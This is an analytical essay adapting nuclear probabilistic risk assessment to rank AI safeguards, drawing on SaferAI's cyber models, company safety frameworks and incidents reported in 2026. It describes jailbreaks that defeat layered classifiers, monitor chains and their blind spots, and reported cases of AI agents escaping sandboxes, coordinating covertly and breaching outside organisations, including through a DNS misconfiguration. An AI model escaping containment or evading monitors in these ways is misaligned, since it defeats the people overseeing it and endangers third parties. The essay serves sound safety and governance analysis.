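*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The method calculates risk by multiplying three quantities: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and the resulting harm. For deliberate misuse, the first quantity is split into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones.

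The probability of success is calculated the same way as in a reactor PRA. Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network with a deceptive email or through a software flaw, and each works 20 percent of the time. The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. If the attacker must then spread through the network and encrypt its files, and each of those steps works half the time, the attack succeeds 9 percent of the time.

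The analysts estimate each factor for a world without AI and then for a world in which attackers use it. Most of the estimates without AI come from crime statistics and case studies. Direct evidence on the effect of AI is scarce, so specialists judge how much an AI system would help attackers if it could solve a particular test problem. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites a precedent in the NRC, which also relies on structured expert judgement for some reactor risks.

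### How far the models have got

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the SaferAI method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, so no attack model has more than 14 steps. The model of ransomware attacks on small businesses has ten factors, which nine cybersecurity experts estimated at five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight attack models, a language model made the estimates while playing five different specialists.

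In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage. The size of the increase is much less certain. Human experts and a language model both made estimates for the ransomware model, and the experts' increase could be more than ten times the language model's. Their probabilities were close, but the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The researchers advise against using the numbers for decisions.

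SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can catch gross errors in estimates that exclude AI's effect, but the test involved only one reviewer and didn't check the estimates of that effect.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to compare the danger thresholds of different AI companies. They multiply yearly attempts, the probability of success and the harm per event, add up the results for all attack pathways, and subtract the harm that would happen without AI. Their starting point for cybercrime is an outside estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are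 their own illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to give a number.

Neither cyber model can rank safeguards. The SaferAI researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, because people still find ways around the safeguards of leading models. They suggest later adding a single factor for the probability that an attacker gets this access. Anterola and colleagues multiply the total harm by one number that depends on how a company releases its model. The number is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the model. They say their evidence is weakest for this number. A developer who wants to compare a classifier with account monitoring would have to split the number into a separate one for each safeguard.

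*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) instead presents a broader framework, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, that covers misuse, malfunction and wider social harm. Assessors trace routes forward from an AI system's abilities to possible harms, and backward from harms to the abilities they would require. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they have too little historical data for exact probabilities.

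### Matching reactor terms to AI safeguards

The reactor calculation carries over if each term has a counterpart.

| Reactor model | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- |
| Core damage frequency | Number of times a year that a defined harm happens |
| Initiating event | An attempt at misuse or theft, or a dangerous action by the AI system |
| Component | Safeguard |
| Failure probability | Share of attempts that get past the safeguard |
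| Minimal cut set | The safeguards that must all fail for an attempt to cause harm |
| Large early release frequency | Yearly frequency of a more severe harm |

Harm is the hardest entry to fill in. Most serious reactor accidents involve core damage, so analysts can count that one physical event. AI harms share no such event. One option is to use a legal definition, as Anterola and colleagues do. Theirs comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and covers risks that contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Counting incidents above such a threshold works much like CDF.

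Even with a definition, some routes are hard to quantify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over an AI system, and that a single AI risk may consist of many interacting scenarios with no agreed way to combine them.

### An invented AI developer

Suppose an AI developer wants to know how often its model will contribute to an incident that costs other people at least $10 million. The developer has five safeguards on three paths to such an incident. All the numbers in this example are invented.

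- **Path 1, misuse by customers.** Criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to use the model for an attack. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, fails with probability 0.5. A classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, fails with probability 0.05. Account monitoring, which looks for suspicious customers and blocks them, fails with probability 0.4.
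- **Path 2, theft.** Once a year, someone tries to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to run it without safeguards. Weight security fails with probability 0.01.
- **Path 3, escape.** An AI agent tries to copy itself to outside servers 0.2 times a year. Network isolation fails with probability 0.01.

| Path | Calculation | Harms per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 | 1.0 |
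| Theft | 1 × 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Escape | 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Total | | 1.012 |

The F-V and RAW results below use yearly harms in place of CDF. F-V is the share of those harms that involve the safeguard's failure, and RAW is the factor by which yearly harms would rise without the safeguard.

| Safeguard | F-V | RAW | Class under the nuclear cut-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | 0.988 | 1.99 | Significant |
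| Classifier | 0.988 | 19.8 | Significant |
| Account monitoring | 0.988 | 2.5 | Significant |
| Weight security | 0.0099 | 1.98 | Significant |
| Network isolation | 0.002 | 1.2 | Low |

Four of the five safeguards exceed at least one of the cut-offs, which are an F-V of 0.005 and a RAW of 2, so the developer could relax its assurance only for network isolation. At South Texas, by comparison, 76 percent of the safety-related equipment was low in significance.

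F-V is the same for all three misuse safeguards because they are in the same cut set. RAW differs between them, as it did for valve S and its backup. Losing the classifier would let through 20 times as many misuse attempts, while losing refusal training, which already fails half the time, would only double the number. A low RAW may therefore just mean that a safeguard is weak.

### A failure shared by two safeguards

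The calculation so far assumes that a request that gets past refusal training is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier. That is doubtful if the developer used the same examples for refusal training and for the classifier, because an attacker might then find a disguise that gets a request past both.

Suppose such a shared failure has probability 0.01. It adds a cut set with a frequency of 100 × 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 harms a year, and raises the total to 1.412. If the shared failure were certain, only account monitoring would remain on the misuse path and the total would be about 40. Its RAW is therefore about 28, above the nuclear cut-off of 20 for common-cause events, and its F-V is 0.28.

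The shared failure also reduces the relative benefit of improving the classifier. Without it, halving the classifier's failure probability would cut the total from 1.012 to 0.512, or 49 percent. With it, the same improvement cuts the total from 1.412 to 0.912, or 35 percent. The developer might gain more by training the classifier on different data, even if its average error rate stayed the same.

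The SaferAI method can represent a shared cause by linking several steps to it. However, Murray and colleagues left the more advanced techniques for modeling dependence out of the cyber example in their methodology paper for simplicity.

### Why almost every safeguard is significant

The result follows largely from the small size of the model. The F-V values of all the components add up to the average number of components in a cut set, weighted by how frequent each cut set is. In the AI example the sum is 2.98, because nearly all the risk comes from a cut set of three safeguards. For every F-V to be 0.005 or less, that sum would have to be spread over at least 596 components, and the developer has five.

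At South Texas, about 2,400 components had PRA rankings. If the average cut set there contained four component failures, the average F-V would be about 0.0017, well below the cut-off. The cut-offs could therefore pick out the equipment that mattered more than most.

Existing AI risk models have the same problem as the invented one. In each of SaferAI's models, the attacker must succeed at every step. Making any one step impossible would reduce the expected damage to zero, so every step has an F-V of 1. Adding more steps to the same path wouldn't change this.

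A developer could build a larger risk model by splitting each safeguard into parts. Suppose two servers run the classifier, each is down with probability 0.01, and requests go through unscreened if both are down. If the faults are independent, the classifier's failure probability of 0.05 includes 0.0001 from both servers being down. Each server has an F-V of 0.002 and a RAW of 1.2. Both servers are low in significance because each backs up the other, and Section 50.69 was written to relax requirements on components like these.

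The importance calculation works for servers, power supplies and logging systems, but not for a classifier's ability to recognize a harmful request. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that engineers can't break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power supply. Treating the whole safeguard as one component avoids that problem but leaves the developer only a few large components to sort. The nuclear method may be more useful for the equipment that supports AI safeguards than for the safeguards themselves.

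More detail also takes more work and can reduce accuracy. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that narrow steps force analysts to choose particular routes and leave out others that an expert judging the whole task might have considered. Even at the present level of detail, experts may need up to a month of part-time work for a single model.

### Resetting the thresholds

The simplest change would be to raise the F-V cut-off, perhaps to 0.1. In the example, weight security would then rank low in significance along with network isolation. RAW would not prevent this. Losing weight security completely would add one harm a year, but customer misuse already causes one, so the total would only about double. However reliable weight security became, its RAW would stay just under 2.

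That is a poor reason to relax it, because doubling the risk here would add one serious incident a year, compared with only 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ core damage accidents a year at the invented plant.

Fixed limits like those Kress and Apostolakis discussed for reactors would deal with this. The developer could calculate how many more harms a year would occur without each safeguard.

| Safeguard lost | Added harms per year |
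| --- | --- |
| Classifier | 19 |
| Account monitoring | 1.5 |
| Refusal training | 1.0 |
| Weight security | 0.99 |
| Network isolation | 0.198 |

If the limit were 0.1, all five safeguards would be significant. If it were 0.5, network isolation would again have low significance. The figures for weight security and network isolation would not depend on how common customer misuse is, which removes the masking effect. But someone has to choose the limit. The NRC has figures for an acceptable increase in CDF, whereas Anterola and colleagues found that AI companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

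The risk sensitivity study also needs adjusting, because it multiplies failure probabilities by 3 to 5, which is impossible for a safeguard that already fails half the time. The study works as intended for network isolation, where a factor of 5 adds only 0.008 harms a year. If the developer relaxed all five safeguards and each became five times as likely to fail, up to a maximum probability of 1, the total would be about 25 harms a year.

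The closest thing to an importance measure in the published AI risk models is a Shapley calculation, which divides a combined effect among the factors that produced it. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues used it to divide the increase in damage caused by AI among the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. No single factor dominated across the nine models.

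The same method could divide credit among safeguards. Together, the three misuse safeguards cut successful attempts by a factor of 100. Refusal training contributes a factor of 2, the classifier 20 and account monitoring 2.5. Because these factors multiply, the method uses their logarithms to divide the credit, which gives shares of 15, 65 and 20 percent. Unlike F-V values, these shares add up to 100 percent. On a single path, though, they come from the logarithm of RAW, so they rank the safeguards in the same order as RAW and don't show how much assurance each one needs.

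### Unequal harm

The example counts every incident above $10 million equally. If a theft instead caused 50 times as much harm as an average misuse incident, and an escape 1,000 times as much, misuse would contribute 1.0 units of harm a year, theft 0.5 and escape 2.0.

| Safeguard | F-V, incidents counted equally | F-V, weighted by harm | RAW, weighted by harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | 0.988 | 0.286 | 1.3 |
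| Classifier | 0.988 | 0.286 | 6.4 |
| Account monitoring | 0.988 | 0.286 | 1.4 |
| Weight security | 0.0099 | 0.143 | 15 |
| Network isolation | 0.002 | 0.571 | 58 |

Network isolation goes from the least important safeguard to the most important. Less extreme weights would also change its class, since its F-V would pass 0.005 if an escape were just 2.6 times as harmful as the other incidents.

The weights may be the least reliable numbers in the model. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues point out that rare, very costly attacks may account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find such extremes hard to estimate. They therefore recommend modelling these attacks separately.

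An AI developer could count catastrophic incidents separately, as reactor analysts do with LERF, to avoid having to weight them against ordinary incidents. If escape were the only path to catastrophe, network isolation would have an F-V of 1 and a RAW of 100 in that count, so the developer would keep full assurance for it. But a separate count covers even fewer safeguards, so nearly all of them are likely to be significant.

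### Uncertain numbers and attackers who adapt

An overstated estimate for one path can make a safeguard on another look less important than it is, as the pessimistic flood estimate did at the invented plant. The number of misuse attempts is a guess, and the SaferAI experts disagreed most about such quantities.

| Misuse attempts per year | Weight security: F-V and RAW | Class | Network isolation: F-V and RAW | Class |
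| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.089 and 9.8 | Significant | 0.018 and 2.8 | Significant |
| 100 | 0.0099 and 1.98 | Significant | 0.002 and 1.2 | Low |
| 1,000 | 0.001 and 1.1 | Low | 0.0002 and 1.02 | Low |

A developer that overestimated misuse could relax its protection against theft even though the theft risk had not changed. Uncertainty about failure probabilities causes a similar problem. If the developer knows only that weight security fails between 0.3 and 3 percent of the time, the F-V of weight security lies between 0.003 and 0.029, a range that includes the cut-off. The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend suit the evidence, but they are often too wide for sorting safeguards.

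Some errors affect every path at once. Developers estimate what attackers could do partly by testing the model's abilities, and those tests may miss some of them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the tests missed so much that the true harm is ten times the estimate. The expected total is then 1.9 times as high, but the F-V and RAW of every safeguard stay the same because the harm from every path grows by the same factor. If the testing error is counted as an event, it has an F-V of 0.47 and a RAW of 5.3, well above those of weight security and network isolation. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect errors of this kind to dominate every other parameter once risk models include them.

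Reactor analysts can also assume that a broken pump doesn't make pipes break more often, but attackers may notice when an AI safeguard fails. If the classifier stopped working and misuse attempts rose from 100 to 500 a year, total harm would be 99 times as high, instead of 20 times. Strengthening a safeguard can also move attackers elsewhere. F-V implies that a perfect classifier would remove 98.8 percent of the harm, but if criminals responded by raising theft attempts from one a year to 20, the classifier would remove only 80 percent. The methodology paper leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though it expects one to exist.

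Attackers can also try again. Suppose each of the 100 misuse attempts consists of 20 different requests, and the failure probabilities for refusal training and the classifier apply to each request separately. A given request has a 0.025 chance of getting past both, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 40 percent. If account monitoring still fails 40 percent of the time, misuse causes about 16 harms a year instead of one. The classifier's RAW falls from 19.8 to 2.5, the same as account monitoring's, because a persistent attacker often gets past the classifier anyway. Account monitoring might fail less often, since repeated requests provide more evidence of misuse.

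The AI system itself may be the adversary on the escape path. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling advanced AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and warn that such a system could find failure paths its designers never considered. The SaferAI method sets the probability of unmodelled paths to zero for simplicity. In the invented example, suppose an agent could bypass network isolation by persuading an employee to copy its files, and did so 0.02 times a year. Escapes would then be 11 times as frequent as calculated, and improving network isolation would prevent fewer than one in ten of them.

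## AI safeguard tests, incidents and assurance rules

AI developers already vary how much assurance they require, but they grade models rather than individual safeguards. They test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and, if so, apply protections chosen for that level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists what the companies' policies share, including tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities and conditions for halting development if the protections are insufficient.

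### Grading by model capability

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. A model crosses one if it could do any of the following:

- help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
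- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it wide access;
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

For the first threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, access controls for trusted users, continual searches for jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards) and various security measures. Earlier versions of the policy had fixed lists of controls for each level. The company now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers against which that argument should hold. Anthropic must discuss how effective its mitigations are in Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. It has no procedure for deciding whether one safeguard, such as a classifier,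 needs more evidence than another, such as account controls.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to grading individual safeguards. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement abilities, and rates each as High or Critical when a model crosses a threshold. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls, while a High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against malicious users and, for large-scale internal use, against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend). OpenAI chooses an efficacy measure and a threshold for each safeguard. This resembles setting a reliability target, but the framework gives no values for the efficacy thresholds and has no rule making them stricter for more important safeguards.

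In May 2025, Anthropic used reasoning much like that of 50.69 to exclude sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. It argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and that a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, was more likely to give them that access than a stolen model. The few employees capable of theft therefore made little difference to the total risk. This argument ranks risks by importance without using numbers, and it has the weakness of a relative measure. Theft looks minor because the risk from jailbreaks is so large, just as misuse by customers masked weight security in the invented AI example. If the classifiers improved, theft would account for more of the remaining risk and the exclusion would need to be reconsidered.

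Both companies also allow themselves to judge their safeguards relative to the rest of the industry. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic says it can't commit to its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. Thomas Kress's objection to relative thresholds for reactors applies here too, because a more dangerous industry makes any one company's contribution look smaller. OpenAI's first condition limits this effect but sets no threshold for a meaningful increase.

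Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, define risk tiers mainly by model capability and must make their safety measures robust against deliberate attack. The code doesn't rank those measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight.

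### Integrity levels in other industries

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades each safety function separately. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause harm without the function and how severe that harm would be, then work out how much the function must reduce the risk. The required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level.

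| Safety integrity level | Probability that the function fails when needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once in 10 years without an automatic shut-off, and its owner will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which is level 2.

The level depends on a fixed target for that hazard instead of a share of total risk, so a pessimistic estimate for some other hazard can't lower it. Higher levels also require stricter design and testing methods, because the standard treats software faults as design errors without a meaningful failure rate. AI developers could adopt the stricter methods more easily than the fixed targets. Refusal training and account monitoring in the invented example, which fail 50 and 40 percent of the time, would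 not reach even level 1, nor would most safeguards that a determined attacker can defeat with enough tries.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument covers the whole system, it could in principle state each safeguard's role. Safety cases came to AI from older safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

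On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

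OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning and call for manual review of training data, tamper-proof records of agent activity, and repeated attacks on the company's sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run code). The same guidelines apply to every frontier run, whatever its calculated risk.

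By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying on different protections at different stages. During training, the company depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less sure that the model is aligned. Once employees and customers use the model, alignment and system-level controls matter more.

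This rough judgement of importance is consistent with the nuclear practice of ranking equipment separately for full power and shutdown. A sandbox that is the main barrier during training may do little for a model that customers run on their own computers, so a single rating for each safeguard would hide differences in its importance.

OpenAI's latest proposal would again grade models by capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to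 compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

### What safeguard tests measure

Published tests of AI safeguards often report how much effort a skilled attacker needs, but F-V and RAW require a failure probability. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. To turn these times into a failure probability, an analyst would have to estimate who will attack and how long they'll keep trying.

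When testers do report a success rate, it can vary widely with the attack. For *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, some of them from the Institute, built a layered defence from classifiers that screened a model's inputs and outputs. On a set of clearly harmful requests, the first attacks they tried never succeeded, but an attack designed to defeat the layers in stages succeeded 71 percent of the time.

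An attacker who can defeat safeguards one layer at a time needs far fewer tries. Suppose two independent layers each let through one in 100 variations of a request. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about 10,000 tries. One who can tell when a single layer has let something through needs about 100 tries for each layer, or 200 in all. The second layer then adds only 100 tries, even though the layers are independent in the sense that a PRA analyst would use.

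Layers can also fail for the same reason. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail, to see how far the techniques' weaknesses overlap. The comparison is based on argument rather than experiment, so a developer can use it to decide where to look for common causes of failure but not to estimate their probability.

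Developers sometimes create such links on purpose. Anthropic's October 2024 plan, still available online (Anthropic, 2026), had four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring classifiers, and jailbreak detection with rapid response. Anthropic planned to update the real-time classifiers with data from the monitoring layer. This should improve them, but attacks that the monitoring layer misses would produce no training data for the real-time classifiers.

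### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta's models also reached real organisations during tests.

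On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got past the company's network isolation and gained limited internet access by using a faulty configuration of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The invented AI example assumes that an agent escapes once in 500 years. OpenAI had two escapes in about ten weeks. These don't count as the same event as the one in the example, since the September escape apparently caused no harm on the example's scale of $10 million. But a developer who had used the example's figures to put network isolation in the low class would have had to revise those figures by September.

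Both escapes involved parts that a list of safeguards might omit. A DNS server exists to make the network function, so an engineer might well not think of it as a safety device. In nuclear terms, it could be RISC-2, the category for equipment that is not labelled safety-related but whose failure matters to risk. OpenAI's changes after July fit this reading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and redesigned its network so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. The September guidelines add that developers should attack every service a model could touch during training, such as an internet cache.

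A DNS filter could also count as part of network isolation, just as the cooling-water pipes in NEI's example could belong to either of two systems. This choice matters less than the RISC-2 duty to have a valid basis for the performance the risk model assumes. A developer whose safety case relies on a model being unable to reach the internet would need evidence for each service that blocks access, including its current configuration.

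Not all infrastructure would qualify. In the invented example, either of the two redundant classifier servers can fail without consequence. Infrastructure matters when several protections share it or when misconfiguring it opens a route around the main barrier.

Before the July incident, OpenAI tiered its monitoring informally. It focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the highest-risk work, and did not monitor every other run in which models used tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation, which by that description was outside the focus. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability level.

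### The preconditions of 50.69

An owner can use 50.69 only after meeting several conditions, and AI developers meet them to very different degrees.

The rule starts from a PRA that outside experts have reviewed against a published standard. AI developers have written threat assessments but no comparable model of total risk, and the cyber models described earlier leave safeguards out. Anthropic has promised a full external review of a Risk Report only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must be experts with no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews and calls its own an experiment. Its reviewers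 also have no agreed standard like the one used for PRAs.

OpenAI's Safeguards Reports contain a partial counterpart to sorting whole systems. In them, OpenAI matches each way severe harm could happen with the safeguards and security controls against it. An analyst could use this map to find every function of a safeguard, if the map included services like DNS. The people who draw the map can still miss a route to harm, and the September incident happened after two months of work on the network.

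The defense in depth check has a looser counterpart in AI safeguards. Both companies describe four layers of protection, but neither sets a minimum number for a given kind of event. Counting the layers also takes care. OpenAI's monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which can raise an alert. If each of three stages catches 95 percent of the dangerous cases it receives, the chain misses about 14 percent, because a case that the first stage overlooks never reaches the others. Three independent monitors with the same catch rate that each examined everything would miss about one case in 8,000. NEI's check would treat the chain as a single train. The chain uses less computing power than independent monitors would, but OpenAI still estimates that monitoring uses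 about 20 percent as much as running the models it watches.

No developer has published a bounding sensitivity study. The factor of 3 to 5 used in nuclear studies would not have covered the rise from 0 to 71 percent in *STACK*. A developer could instead assume that every low-rated safeguard fails completely and check whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers have some practice with this kind of test. OpenAI measures dangerous abilities on versions of its models that almost never refuse, which amounts to removing refusal training. It also suggests that testers train a deliberately hostile agent to see whether the monitors catch it, which amounts to assuming that alignment has failed. As long as the test environment is realistic and secure, a developer can therefore observe the effect of losing a safeguard, which plant analysts only calculate when they use RAW for a pump. Switching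 off several safeguards at once would show their combined effect.

The rule requires a qualified panel, and OpenAI has one in its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision, and one of its committees can review it. The September guidelines would be stricter. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A veto is a stronger check than NEI's simple majority, but a nuclear panel can't vote down a significant rating from the internal events PRA, and OpenAI's reviewers aren't bound by any such calculation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide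 together.

Performance monitoring is the precondition that AI developers are best placed to meet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because the company built the system with the July attack in mind. OpenAI has since added a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

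These response times are good, but a nuclear owner compares observed failures with the rate assumed in the sensitivity study, and the AI companies have published no such rate. The appropriate rate may also change quickly. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, so a monitor's record with one model may overstate how well it would work with the next. A developer would need to re-sort its safeguards for each major model, far more often than a nuclear owner re-sorts plant components.

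### The case for tiering

People who can judge AI safeguards independently are scarce. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months, or 24 person-months, to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

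The EU code excuses developers from using outside evaluators if they search early and can't find qualified ones. New audit requirements such as Illinois's will draw on the same small group of evaluators. If evaluators can examine only a few safeguards closely, they need a method for choosing which ones, and importance figures would at least make the choice explicit.

Scarce expert time is a reason to rank safeguards by importance, but not to relax assurance for the lower-ranked ones. An evaluator can start with the safeguard whose loss would do the most harm while every other safeguard keeps its current level of assurance. Ranking also takes expert time, because someone has to build the risk model, and the people able to check it are largely those whose time the ranking is supposed to save.

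A stronger argument for tiering is that developers already do it. OpenAI monitored what it considered the riskiest work first, and Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard. Anthropic published its reasons, but outsiders didn't learn how selective OpenAI's monitoring had been until after the July attack. A formal procedure would have produced written reasons, a panel decision and a review date. Someone could then have asked why evaluations of models with strong cyber abilities were not being monitored.

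However, a formal procedure can also make a guess look like a result. Anyone using the invented example's figures would have rated network isolation low in importance a few months before two isolation failures at one company. The procedure would have helped only if it had required analysts to consider how little they knew about escapes.

### The case against tiering

The lack of data is an obvious objection to classifying AI safeguards this way. American reactors had decades of failure records for pumps and valves when the NRC wrote 50.69, but their owners still struggle to detect a tripled failure rate in a group of 200 valves.

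But AI safeguards are much easier to test. The 4,000 tests that would take such a plant five years could take a developer an afternoon. If none of 4,000 varied requests gets past a classifier, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure probability for requests of that kind is below about 0.00075. That bound may not hold for other kinds of requests, as the *STACK* result shows. More tests of the same kind don't solve this, just as opening a valve in a dry room is weak evidence of how it would work in steam. The reply therefore works for servers, alert systems and shutdown commands, which face ordinary faults, but mostly fails for classifiers, which face people trying to defeat them.

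Attackers also respond to how safeguards are classified. If a developer relaxed assurance on a safeguard because its importance figure was low, attackers who found it weaker would concentrate on it, and the figure would then be wrong. Earthquakes, by contrast, don't become more likely when a plant stops testing a pump. None of the eleven provisions that 50.69 lifts concerns protection against sabotage.

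A developer could respond by keeping its classification secret and basing it on the harm that would follow if attackers defeated the safeguard, regardless of how rarely they do so now. The Arkansas method similarly assumes that a pipe has already broken. But secrecy makes outside review harder, and a rule based only on consequences would leave few safeguards in the low class. These measures would also not stop a capable model from probing its own environment and finding the weak parts without a published list. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack its research systems for this reason.

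Developers would also choose the threats, estimate the numbers and decide which of their own safeguards needed less work, while competing to release models sooner. Nuclear owners classify their own equipment too, but the NRC and outside reviewers check their work. Anthropic's yearly outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

The companies can cite decisions that slowed their own work as evidence of good faith. OpenAI halted its most advanced training, which it says hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic said it was delaying the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks for reasons unrelated to any incident. The companies are also giving outsiders more access. Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, which may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

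Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz points out that the November agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of evaluators with employee-level access.

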